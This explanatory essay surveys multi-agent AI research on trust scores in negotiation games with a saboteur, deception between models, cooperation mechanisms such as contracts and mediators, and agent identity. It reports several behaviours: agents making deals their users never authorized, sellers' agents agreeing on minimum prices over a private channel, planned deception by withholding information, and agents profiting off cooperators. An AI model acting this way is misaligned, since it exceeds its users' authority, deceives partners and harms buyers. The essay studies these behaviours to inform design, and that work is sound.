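There is a case for letting agents make such deals. A user who sends an agent to bargain expects it to give something up, and a user whose agent never concedes may end up with a broken program. People also can't supervise every clash between agents, especially if clashes become as common as Anthropic expects. On this view, the Go agent got its user the best result available.

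However, an agent told to move a program to Go can choose how to do it, and it isn't obviously free to choose Rust instead. The clinic's procedure authorized agents to move routine patients, and one of the researchers on the compute cluster had told his agent to drop as many tests as necessary. The users in the language experiment had given no such permission, so an agent that kept its agreement with the other agents broke its user's instructions.

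Agents can avoid much of this problem by agreeing to a truce without deciding which language to use. An agent can reasonably stop work, remove harmful software and leave the Python version in place without asking, because users can later recover anything they lose. A permanent choice of language abandons two users' goals, so people should make that choice unless they have told their agents how to settle it.

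The users also need to know about the conflict. If three people in one organization have ordered three different migrations, they probably haven't talked to each other, or one of the orders is out of date. A tournament can't show which, and the users may not discover the disagreement until somebody opens the finished code and finds the wrong language.

As with a question about a purchase, waiting for an answer is worthwhile if the delay does less harm than the mistakes it is likely to prevent. The Python program still works during the wait, and reversing a finished migration could take many hours, so waiting would probably do less harm. On the compute cluster, where delay uses up the budget, agents may do better to act at once on whatever authority they have.

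If each agent asks only its own user whether to continue with the migration, all three users may say yes, and the conflict will resume. If the agents instead send all three users one message listing the incompatible instructions and what they have paused, the users will have what they need to decide.

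## Whom agents trust, and whether they act on it

The agents that fought over one program's language mistook colleagues with conflicting orders for enemies. Agents can also make the opposite mistake and take a party that wants a negotiation to fail for an ordinary hard bargainer. Agents that meet the same parties repeatedly can learn who is obstructing them, but this helps their users only if the agents then propose and vote differently. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested both steps in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, using a series of negotiation games called TASMAN.

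### A party that wants no deal

In one game, a delivery company called SkyDrop Logistics wants permits for small freight depots at the curb. It negotiates with the city's transport department, a privacy and neighborhood coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. They have to settle five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible packages. Each party has a private point value for every option, adding up to 100 for its ideal package, and receives a fixed payoff if there is no deal, which is 62 for SkyDrop. Only eight to ten packages per game give all four honest parties at least their no-deal payoff.

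The aviation board is a saboteur. Its no-deal payoff is above 100, so it does best when every proposal fails. It pretends to have ordinary priorities, and the other parties don't know that anyone wants to block a deal.

In each round, one party proposes a package and the others vote without seeing each other's votes. A package passes if four of the five parties accept it, counting the proposer. The saboteur therefore can't block a deal alone, but it can if one honest party also votes no. If nothing passes in 15 rounds, the game ends without a deal.

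The same parties play 20 different games in a row. The agents remember nothing from earlier games except a private trust score for each of the other parties. Scores run from 0 to 1 and start at 0.5. After each game, the agents read the public record and update their scores using their own judgment, a rubric with five measures of obstruction, or the beta reputation system.

### The beta reputation score

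In its basic form, the beta reputation score depends on how many promises a party has kept and broken:

trust = (kept + 1) / (kept + broken + 2)

Eight kept promises and two broken ones give (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. The added 1 and 2 start a stranger at 0.5 and keep the score from becoming extreme on little evidence, so a single kept promise gives 0.67 rather than 1. The score is the best estimate of how often the party keeps its promises, assuming every rate was equally likely at the start.

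Sarker and colleagues replace the count of promises with observations that a language model draws from the public record. A party receives a favorable observation for accepting an offer that meets its own stated conditions, and an unfavorable one for demanding an option and then rejecting it when someone offers it. Refusing a deal doesn't alone count against a party. Each agent also keeps its own records, whereas the original system combines reports from many sources.

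The other change is that each game adds only one unit of evidence, however many observations it contains. Eight favorable observations and two unfavorable ones in the first game count as 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a score of 1.8/3, or 0.6. As in the original system, evidence fades over time, here losing a tenth of its weight after each game. If the second game is entirely favorable, the totals become 1.72 and 0.18, and the score rises to 0.70. Even a perfect record can't raise the score above 0.92, and one entirely unfavorable game would then lower it to about 0.83. A party therefore can't build up so much credit that later obstruction hardly affects its score.

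In the games with two hard bargainers, this method gave honest parties average scores of 0.75 to 0.80, while the saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51. The agents recognized the saboteur mainly because everyone else had earned higher scores. That works in a fixed group of five, but in an open market a newcomer with a score of 0.5 would look much like a saboteur.

### Accurate scores without better deals

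Sarker and colleagues count the saboteur as identified when an agent gives it a lower score than every other party. Guessing would succeed at most a quarter of the time. By the fifth game with two hard bargainers, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast identified the saboteur in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments, depending on the model and method. Over all 20 games, the beta score was the most dependable method, identifying the saboteur in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments. Gemini agents did best with their own judgment and worst with the rubric, while the reverse was true of Grok agents.

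Some agents received only their scores and a short definition of trust. Others also received advice on using them, such as not waiting for a distrusted party to come around and building packages that can pass without its vote. Two control groups received the same advice with uninformative scores. These are the percentages of games that ended in a deal, with ranges covering the three scoring methods:

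| What the agents received | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 41.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 36.5 |
| Scores only | 41.0–46.5 | 35.5–45.0 | 47.0–53.0 | 43.0–48.5 |
| Scores and advice | 50.5–53.5 | 58.0–68.5 | 45.0–50.5 | 42.5–52.5 |
| Advice, every score fixed at 0.5 | 36.5 | 49.0 | 41.5 | 31.0 |
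| Advice, random scores | 46.5 | 55.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |

Scores alone never produced a statistically clear improvement. With advice, Grok agents' deal rate was up to 23 percentage points higher than without scores. Adding the advice changed Gemini agents' results by at most 4 points in either direction, although their scores were often more accurate. The controls suggest that the advice needs real information to work, but Grok agents still gained 10 points with random scores in one setting. That gain could be chance, or the advice may have helped a little by itself.

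The *trust–agreement gap* is the difference between the agreement rate a model could reach with its scores under the best possible instructions and the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can try every instruction, but any instruction that raises the rate gives a minimum size for the gap. The researchers therefore took the scores that Grok agents had formed without advice and gave them to Grok agents with advice. In games with one hard bargainer, this raised the agreement rate with beta scores from 35.5% to 66.0%. The gap was thus at least 30.5 points, and at least 47% of the failed games would have ended in agreement if the agents had used the same scores better. The gap was at least 28 points with the rubric and at least 16.5 with the agents' own judgment. With two hard bargainers, the increases were only 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

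### Why the right suspicion led to the wrong vote

Many failed games came close to a deal. An honest party proposed a package that suited all the honest parties, but one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected it. With two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of failed games among Gemini agents with trust scores and up to 48% among Grok agents.

The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was but misjudged how much its own vote mattered. A package can pass despite one rejection, so an agent that expects the saboteur to vote no should realize that its own vote may decide the result. Agents recognized this in only 0.8% of such cases. One instead expected the saboteur's rejection to defeat the deal "regardless of my vote".

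Holding out can make sense if a better offer is likely. Suppose SkyDrop can accept a package worth 75 or hold out for one worth 85, and gets 62 if there is no deal. It should reject the first package only if it has at least a 57% chance of getting the second, which is a lot to expect when half of all games end without a deal.

Part of this stubbornness comes from the instructions, which told hard bargainers to reject by default any package that barely beat their no-deal payoff and to ignore the running clock. A hard bargainer that followed them would lose some deals however well it understood the saboteur. The advice also gave agents the inference they were missing, that the saboteur's vote uses up the one rejection a package can survive. The gap therefore measures the benefit of help with bargaining strategy as well as help with trust.

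The gap may also be small for other models. Without any trust scores, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a deal in 94.5% of games, almost always on terms better for them than no deal. Sarker and colleagues focused on the two models that had room to improve and that seldom accepted deals worse than no deal, so their results don't show how common the gap is.

### A lying scout and a truthful dissenter

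In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how agents deal with false reports. One agent, the listener, makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it can't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on four scripted scouts, each of which reports on part of the world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision, and nobody warns the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

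The scouts' reports overlap, so the listener can compare them to catch the liar. When two scouts disagree about whether a road is fast or slow, the listener can't tell which is wrong, but if a third independently agrees with one of them, the other is probably the liar. The listener should then also discount what that scout reports about roads nobody else has seen. As the rate of lying rose, agents running on Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

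Anthropic's second test rewards the opposite behavior. Four agents have to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, and the facts they all share favor the worse one. Individual agents also hold facts that no other agent has, and these should settle the choice in favor of the better option. The agents discuss the choice and then vote.

Suppose all four agents know three points in favor of Anna and one in favor of Ben, and each also knows one more point for Ben that the others don't. Each agent then knows three points for Anna and two for Ben, although together they know five for Ben. If the agents vote on what they know at the start, they will all wrongly choose Anna.

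Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, but groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. Choosing at random would have been correct half the time. The choices themselves were easy, since a single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

Psychologists have used such tasks, called hidden profiles, since the 1980s. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of the human studies that found groups spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member knows. For a group to succeed, the members who hold the decisive facts have to mention them and insist on them, and the others have to believe them. Success rates alone don't show which of these steps failed.

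An agent that discounts whoever disagrees with the majority will soon ignore the lying scout, but it will also ignore the member with the decisive fact. An agent that believes every new claim will listen to both. Anthropic therefore argues that adjusting one overall level of trust can't solve both problems.

The two cases differ in how much evidence the majority's agreement provides. Two scouts who have each seen a slow road provide independent evidence against the third. Three colleagues who prefer Anna because they read the same summary provide no more evidence than the summary does, and none of them has seen anything that contradicts the fourth member's fact. An agent that asks where the others got their information can therefore do well in both tests, as Mythos 5 agents did.

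### Source, claim and incentive

How much an agent should believe a lone dissenter depends on how likely the dissenter would be to make the same report if it were false. Suppose the shared facts make option A 80% likely to be better, and one member reports a private fact that would settle the choice in favor of B. Assume the member would certainly report this fact if B were better. If A is better, a member with nothing to gain might still report it by mistake 5% of the time. The report then raises the probability of B from 20% to 83%, and the group should switch. But if the member earns a commission on B and would invent the fact half of the time when A is better, the probability rises only to 33%, and the group should stay with A unless it can check the claim.

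Psychologists use the term *epistemic vigilance* for attention to such differences. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of vigilance in language models, describes it as monitoring both how reliable others are and what motivates them. A source's past accuracy is useful evidence, but it can mislead when the source or its incentives change. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) trained agents to learn from past exchanges which of their peers to rely on. The agents' accuracy fell considerably when the researchers reversed which peers were reliable. The agents sometimes still rejected wrong answers from a peer they trusted, which suggests that they judged the answer as well as the peer.

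In TASMAN, voters can work out what a package is worth to them by adding up their own points, and they get those points if it passes, whoever proposed it. Distrust is relevant to the proposer's promises about later offers, but it doesn't change the value of the current package. Agents often didn't separate that value from the proposer's trustworthiness. When a package was worth more to them than no deal, they accepted it 46% to 58% of the time if they trusted the proposer and 19% to 42% of the time if they distrusted it. One agent rejected a package worth 77 points to it, when no deal would have given it 67, and cited the proposer's low trust score as a reason.

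When checking costs something, an agent also has to consider whether the result could change its decision. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios with stated costs and probabilities so that they could calculate the best choice at each of three steps. In one scenario, testing a junior colleague costs 0.30 and reduces expected losses by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models ran the test. In 32 scenarios where no test was worthwhile, Claude Sonnet 5 ran one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. More than half of the unnecessary tests across all the models would have been worthless even if they were free, because no result would have changed the best decision.

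Human institutions also treat trust as conditional. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. All the models Anthropic tested understood in the abstract that sources have incentives and that consensus isn't proof, but they weren't disposed to act on this without a prompt. The Grok agents had the same problem when they had good scores but no advice.

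### Do trust scores measure a disposition?

The trust score an agent reports may or may not predict what it will do. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) compared reported trust with behavior in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*. They tried to build trust between copies of the same model with friendly conversation, prewritten dialogues, or instructions describing a long collaboration. They then gave the model a psychological questionnaire about its partner, offered it investments that depended on the partner's honesty, and measured how easily the partner could persuade it.

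The ways of building trust that raised questionnaire scores most were not reliably the ones that changed behavior most, and the correlations between the two measures were low or strongly negative. All three approaches made the models easier to persuade, even though the partner's arguments stayed the same and the friendly talk was unrelated to the topic. The models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, are now old, but it is still reasonable to be wary of questionnaires, since a model may report trust simply to be agreeable.

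The trust scores in TASMAN have a better basis, because agents derive them from a record of votes and statements. But their meaning can vary with the agent's role. When Grok agents used their own judgment and had advice, hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while the more accommodating parties gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers were partly rating consistency, since they often took the saboteur's constant rejections as a sign that it was predictable and reliable. The accommodating parties were rating its willingness to cooperate. The beta score and the rubric largely removed this difference by defining what counts toward trust.

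The replayed scores are stronger evidence that a score isn't a disposition to act a certain way. With identical scores, agents reached agreement in 35.5% or 66.0% of games, depending on their instructions. They also had no memory of earlier games, so when they voted, the score was a number in their instructions. The score is a useful record for an agent to consult, but knowing how the agent will behave requires observing how it uses the score.

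*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how much an agent pays to check a teammate's work. Four agents need a four-part password to escape a room, and each knows only its own part. Checking a teammate's part costs a coin, and an agent that submits a wrong password dies. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that makes it either reliable or unreliable. Chen compares agents that remember earlier games with copies that don't, so that a model's general caution doesn't count as distrust.

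With memory and a reliable teammate, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks than they did without memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reduced its checks. In games with an unreliable teammate, only 44% of its agents survived, compared with 74% to 84% for the other models. Nobody submitting a password caused 99% of its deaths. Constant checking kept its agents from acting, though this would hurt them less in a game with a milder penalty for delay.

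Chen also reports that after a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked mainly the teammate responsible, while Opus and Sonnet became wary of the whole team. Two results weaken the claim about Opus and Sonnet. After a single failure in the first game, Sonnet agents made no more checks than with a teammate who never failed (2.19 per game against 2.20). After two failures in a row, Opus and Sonnet both aimed more than half of their checks at the teammate responsible.

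Sonnet agents aimed 57% of their checks at a teammate whose two failures came together, and 24% at one whose failures were spread out. The changed beta formula would favor the opposite, because it gives more weight to recent evidence. If a teammate fails twice in the first five games, its trust score is 0.61 when the failures come in games 1 and 2, but 0.56 when they come in games 1 and 5. Agents see only indirect signs of a failure, so two in a row may have been easier to notice.

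Even agents that act on their trust can trust too much or too little. Chu and Huang gave models 36 pairs of histories and checked whether their choices changed when the evidence called for it. Claude Sonnet 5 changed or kept its choice correctly in every pair, but both choices were right in only 86% of pairs. After a partner's success it bought protection it didn't need, and after a failure it bought even more. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice for both histories in every pair. It also made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of the main scenarios. Those scenarios stated every cost and probability, whereas agents in TASMAN had to work out why a trust score should affect their vote.

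## Contracts, mediators, reputation and verified identity

Even good judgment about whom to trust doesn't change what the other side gains by breaking a promise. Repeated dealings, public records, mediators and enforced contracts can all make cooperation the better choice, even for an agent that cares only about its own user.

### Making it pay to keep a promise

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-party social dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, an agent does better by defecting, whatever the other agent does.

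If the agents expect to meet again, each can threaten to stop cooperating for good after a defection. An agent that defects then gets 5 now but only 1 in each later round, where it could have had 3. Let w be the weight of the next round relative to the current one, for example the probability that there will be a next round. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − w), and defecting is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good if

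w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation between two agents without an outside enforcer, but only if they don't know which round is the last. If they know, both will defect in that round because neither can be punished afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If retaliation is permanent, a single misunderstanding also ends cooperation for good.

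Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can use a public record of each other's past behavior. An agent that cheats one partner then loses the cooperation of others who read about it.

An enforced penalty for defecting works even if the agents meet only once. If the penalty is above 2, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Cooperating is also better against a defector, because it yields 0, while defecting yields 1 minus the penalty. A contract can set the penalty by requiring a lone defector to pay its partner. If the payment is 2.5, both agents end up with 2.5.

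A mediator needs neither money nor a second meeting. Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate on behalf of both agents if both hand over their decision, and defect on behalf of an agent that hands over alone. An agent then gets the following payoffs:

| The agent's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner uses the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |
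| Use the mediator | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Using the mediator is never worse than the other choices, and it is strictly better when the partner uses it too. The agents have to trust the mediator to act as announced, but they don't have to trust each other.

### Testing the four arrangements

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared all four arrangements using the same language models. They also proved that each arrangement can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. For repeated play and public records, the proof requires a high enough chance of another round. But everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under every arrangement, so one can't predict from the proof what agents will do.

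The test used four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the threshold for permanent retaliation is again 1/2.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each decide whether to contribute one unit to a pool. The pool grows by half and everyone gets an equal share. Each player ends with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a lone free rider gets 2.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that amount. Otherwise the one with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Naming 4 is therefore better than matching a partner's 5, naming 3 is better than matching a 4, and the same reasoning leads both players down to 2.
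- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to entrust another $4 to a partner who already holds $1 and will quadruple whatever it has. The partner decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds equally. Investing and sharing gives each player 10, but a partner that keeps everything gets 20.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers instructed each model to maximize its own points. They ran every combination of models three times, except in the games with public records, where partners changed at random.

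In the repeated games, the agents knew there was an 80% chance of another round and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. That makes retaliation strong enough to deter defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gains one point now, but losing one point in each of the next three rounds is an expected loss of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points.

The agents had to design the terms of the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, all voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to use the winning one.

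In the table, 0% is the payoff when everybody defects and 100% is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The figures for individual games are converted from the average points that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repeated play, same partner | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
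| New partners, with their records | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| New partners, with longer chains of records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Without any arrangement, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. They were told to maximize their own points, and defecting does that in a single round, so this doesn't show that they would cheat a colleague when told to cooperate.

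Contracts did best on average, mainly because of their results in the public goods game. In the trust game, repeated play did better than contracts, and nobody has to enforce it. Two agents that will deal with each other regularly may therefore not need a contract.

The ranking also depends on the kind of problem, and contracts can hinder agents that only need to coordinate. As a control, the researchers ran a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is already stable and the players only have to expect it of each other. Agents scored at least 4.9 out of 5 points with public records but only 4.3 with contracts, because GPT-4o and the Qwen model handled the contracts badly.

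### When partners change

Agents cooperated much less when they met a new partner each round, even though they could see that partner's recent behavior. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they didn't reward cooperation. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet.

In theory, agents need to know more about a partner than whether it defected. Suppose agent A defects against B because B cheated someone earlier. If C sees only that A defected, C may punish A as a cheat, and cooperation can break down even though A was enforcing it. A longer chain of records would show C that B had cheated first. Under one rule that uses such records, an agent loses its good standing only if it defects against partners who were all in good standing.

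The models did worse on average with these longer chains, and Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the added information did more harm than good. That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because they also varied the length of the history and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, and the models did better with the longer chains in two of the five settings.

Another result contradicts the theory more clearly. With the simpler records, the agents' result in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 54% to 41% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. In theory, cooperation with these records should become easier as further rounds become more likely, because a good reputation is then worth more. The agents don't seem to have treated their own reputation as valuable.

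The platform could work out each agent's standing and show only the result, so that agents don't have to interpret a history. The beta reputation score does something similar for promises. Tewolde and colleagues leave public records with built-in rules of this kind to future work. A simple label might help, but the negotiation games with a saboteur showed that agents can have an accurate score and still vote badly.

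### When the agents run on different models

A mediator helps only agents that use it, and the weaker models often didn't. GPT-4o averaged 24% across the four games with mediators, compared with 85% to 87% for Sonnet 4.5 and the two Gemini versions. In some cases it identified handing over to the mediator as the best choice but still chose at random between its options to "stay unpredictable".

Other agents sometimes profited from such mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma with mediators, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.08 points, slightly above the 2 points for mutual cooperation. It could only have done so if some partners cooperated on their own while Sonnet or its mediator defected. The mediator protects the agents that use it, but this can hurt agents that cooperate without it.

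The agents were fairly good at writing contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing the best choice whatever the others did. One good proposal was often enough, because the agents usually recognized it and voted for it. It is essential to the design that every party accepts the contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result that binding promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each side makes them on its own.

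Contracts can also move gains from one user to another. In the public goods game, the Qwen model averaged 1.78 points under contracts, more than the 1.5 that each player gets when everybody contributes. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 that each player gets when nobody contributes. Its results varied so widely between runs that a few bad contracts may explain the average. Still, a group can cooperate almost perfectly while one agent agrees to give up more than its user gains. An agent should check whether its user would do better with the contract than without a deal, as well as whether the group would gain.

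The researchers then simulated a society in which users gradually switch to the models that score best. Without any arrangement, the average result fell from 7% to 2%, because the agents that still cooperated sometimes lost out and disappeared. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, it rose to between 99% and 100%. (The researchers couldn't run this simulation for public records, because each agent's score there depends on a changing set of partners.)

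This result is encouraging because it suggests that competition between agents can strengthen cooperation under the right rules. But users in the simulation could choose only among the same six models, none of which was built to exploit the others. A company might well build a model for that purpose.

Repeated play can also fail when every agent runs on the same model. Anthropic reports that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, its agents settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards.

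### Retaliation and shared resources

Threatening to stop cooperating works less well when many agents draw on one resource. Suppose five agents share a pool of 100 units, and whatever they leave at the end of a round doubles, up to the limit of 100. If each takes 10 per round, they leave 50 and the pool refills completely. If one agent takes 12 per round instead, the pool shrinks to 96, 88, 72 and then 40 over the first four rounds, and in the fifth it can't supply everybody. If that agent takes 20 per round, the pool runs short in the third round.

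The four restrained agents can't punish the fifth by taking more themselves, because that would only empty the pool sooner. They could save the pool by taking 9.5 each, but then they would be taking less to make up for the other agent's excess. Someone who controls access to the pool can do better by limiting what each agent may take.

Piatti and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models with GovSim in 2024. A later study, *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2026), reports that uncooperative behavior could make a shared resource collapse within one to seven rounds. There is little reason to expect newer models to show restraint unprompted. In the public goods game, most of the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested contributed practically nothing without an arrangement to support cooperation.

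With so few rounds to spare, the group has to notice the problem early. Reading the agents' messages for lies isn't enough. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a study of deception between language models, finds that 61% to 93% of the rounds with premeditated deception contained no deceptive message, because the agents planned to mislead by withholding information. When agents could choose to stay silent, their planned deception shifted from false promises to silence.

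Records of what agents take are harder to evade. In the example, the meter on the pool would show the twelve units taken in the first round, regardless of what the agent said about them. A meter is much less useful when the harm comes from an omission, such as not telling a partner about a fault it needed to know about.

### What a trusted link has to guarantee

A contract between agents is worth little if nobody can tell who made it. Suppose B's agent receives the message "We accept: you get the compute, we get the review time." Before B's agent gives up the compute, it needs four separate guarantees:

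- **Identity:** the message comes from A's agent and not from someone using its name.
- **Authority:** A has allowed the agent to give away review time, and to give away this much of it.
- **Integrity:** nobody changed the message on the way.
- **Consequences:** if A's side keeps the review time anyway, B can get compensation or the platform will impose a penalty.

Digital signatures establish a message's integrity and part of the sender's identity. The sender signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. The signature doesn't show who holds the key, so someone both sides trust has to vouch that the key belongs to a particular person or company.

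Authority requires a separate statement from the user, such as "this agent may spend up to $100 on my behalf until Friday". The other side must be able to check the limits and whether the user has withdrawn the permission. Otherwise, an agent with a valid identity can promise things its user never agreed to. The agents that held a tournament to choose a program's language had this problem, and proving who they were wouldn't have solved it.

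Public standards have begun to cover the first three guarantees. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, lets an agent publish a card that describes what it does and how to reach it. The provider can sign the card, and agents exchange messages over encrypted connections. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, establishes an agent's authority to make purchases by having the user sign a mandate that states what the agent may buy.

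These standards alone don't make anybody keep a promise. A signed mandate is good evidence in a dispute, but a payment company, a platform or a court still has to decide the case and enforce the result. Anthropic points out that agents currently enter markets with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". The people and companies behind them have both, which is a good reason to tie an agent's identity to a person or company that can be held responsible.

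### Promises nobody can check

A contract can depend only on what the enforcer can observe. "Pay 5 if the adapted code passes these tests" is enforceable, but "pay 5 if the adaptation is good" is likely to cause a dispute. Many useful promises between agents are like the second, such as promises to read a document carefully or to pass on everything relevant.

Penalties have to be larger when some defections go undetected. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose each agent leaves a deposit with the platform and loses it for defecting. If the platform catches every defection, a deposit of just over 2 is enough. If it catches half of them, the deposit has to be over 4.

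False accusations raise the required deposit further. If the platform also wrongly takes the deposit from one in ten agents that cooperated, defecting raises the risk of losing it by only 40 percentage points, so the deposit has to be over 5. Agents that always cooperate would then lose about half a point per round on average, leaving them with about 2.5. That is still better than the 1 they would get if everybody defected, but users with little money may be unable to put down the deposit.

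### Agents that can be copied or renamed

Public records and retaliation work only if a cheat can't start again under a new name. If new names are free, an agent can take 5 from a trusting partner, drop its name and do the same to the next one. A registration fee of more than 2 per name removes the advantage of cheating, because a habitual cheat has to pay it every time. An honest agent pays only once, but the fee also keeps out newcomers who would have behaved well.

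Copies create a different problem. Suppose an agent normally makes one deal per round, its good name brings it 2 points in each future round, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Its good name is then worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 18 points. Cheating in a single deal gains only 2 points, so it isn't worthwhile. But the agent's operator could start a hundred copies under the same trusted name, make a hundred deals at once and cheat in all of them before anyone reports the first. The operator would gain 200 points and lose 18.

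A platform can prevent this by limiting how much an identity may have at stake at any time, as a bank limits credit. It also has to decide whether a copy of an agent inherits the original's record. A company can keep an agent's name while replacing the model behind it, and the old model's record may be of little use in predicting how the new one will behave. Anthropic notes that people can fork or repurpose an agent at will, which few institutions built for humans have had to consider.

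Attaching the record to the responsible user or company makes renaming harder and covers all the copies. But users lose some privacy, and someone whose agent made an honest mistake may find that no other agent will deal with them.

### Dependence on the operator

The mediators in CoopEval always did what they had announced, but a real operator can favor its own customers, change the terms or go offline. A mediator that handles every decision also learns a lot about its users. A broker that controls the only channel between two traders profits by blocking some good trades.

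Publishing a mediator's full rules lets agents check in advance what it will do in each case. Agents also need a way to verify that the operator follows those rules, and an alternative if it doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator, an agent can stop using the mediator and choose its own action, but an agent that can reach a shared calendar or cart only through the operator has no such alternative.

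### Auctions and shared missions

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* for deliberately designing whole markets for agents, not just single contracts. They expect a large agent economy to emerge on its own, closely linked to the human one, and warn that it could bring systemic economic risk and more inequality. Their proposals, which are untested, include auctions to divide resources fairly, "mission economies" that coordinate agents around collective goals, and infrastructure for trust and accountability.

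A simple auction shows what the first proposal could achieve. Of the two users who share compute and review time, A values them at 8 and 2, and B at 3 and 7. An operator gives each user 100 credits, which are worthless outside the auction. If the agents divide their credits in proportion to these values, A bids 80 on the compute and 20 on the review time, while B bids 30 and 70. A wins the compute and B wins the review time, as in the best give-and-take deal, without either agent having to find out what the other wanted.

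Credits that carry over from one night to the next could also reward patience. Rosa, the researcher whose experiment could wait until Friday, gained nothing that night by admitting it. In an auction, she could save her credits and outbid the others on Friday. But agents would then have a reason to bid less than a resource is worth to them, so private information could again prevent some good trades. Giving users equal credits also treats them as equally important, which an employer with an urgent launch may not want.

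A mission economy would need a clearly defined shared goal and a way to measure progress toward it. Average wait, for example, would be a poor measure for a group of clinics. Agents rewarded for shortening it could cooperate well by giving priority to quick routine cases, while patients with complicated conditions waited longer.

### Cooperation against outsiders

All of these arrangements help agents cooperate, whether or not the result is good for anyone else. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents can use them to collude. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game matched each other's prices even without a direct channel. When they had a private one, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

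Sellers who all keep their prices high have solved a social dilemma among themselves. Suppose 120 buyers will each pay up to 15 for an item that costs every seller 10. Three sellers who all charge 15 share a profit of 600, or 200 each. A seller that charges a cent less gets nearly all of the 600 once, but earns nothing afterwards if the others retaliate by cutting their prices to cost. With n equal sellers and this retaliation, keeping the price high is at least as profitable as undercutting if sellers value profit in the next round at 1 − 1/n or more of the same profit now. That threshold is two thirds for three sellers and seven eighths for eight.

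Agents can easily meet that condition when they update prices every few minutes, because the next round is then almost as valuable as the current one. Rivals can also see any price cut in a public listing at once, so they can retaliate quickly. The same records and frequent dealings that would help colleagues share a cluster also help sellers keep prices high.

Closing private channels is therefore not enough. A platform could refuse to enforce contracts that set prices, as courts do, but sellers who match listed prices don't need a contract. It could also make sellers wait longer between price changes, which would keep undercutting profitable for longer but would also slow honest price cuts.
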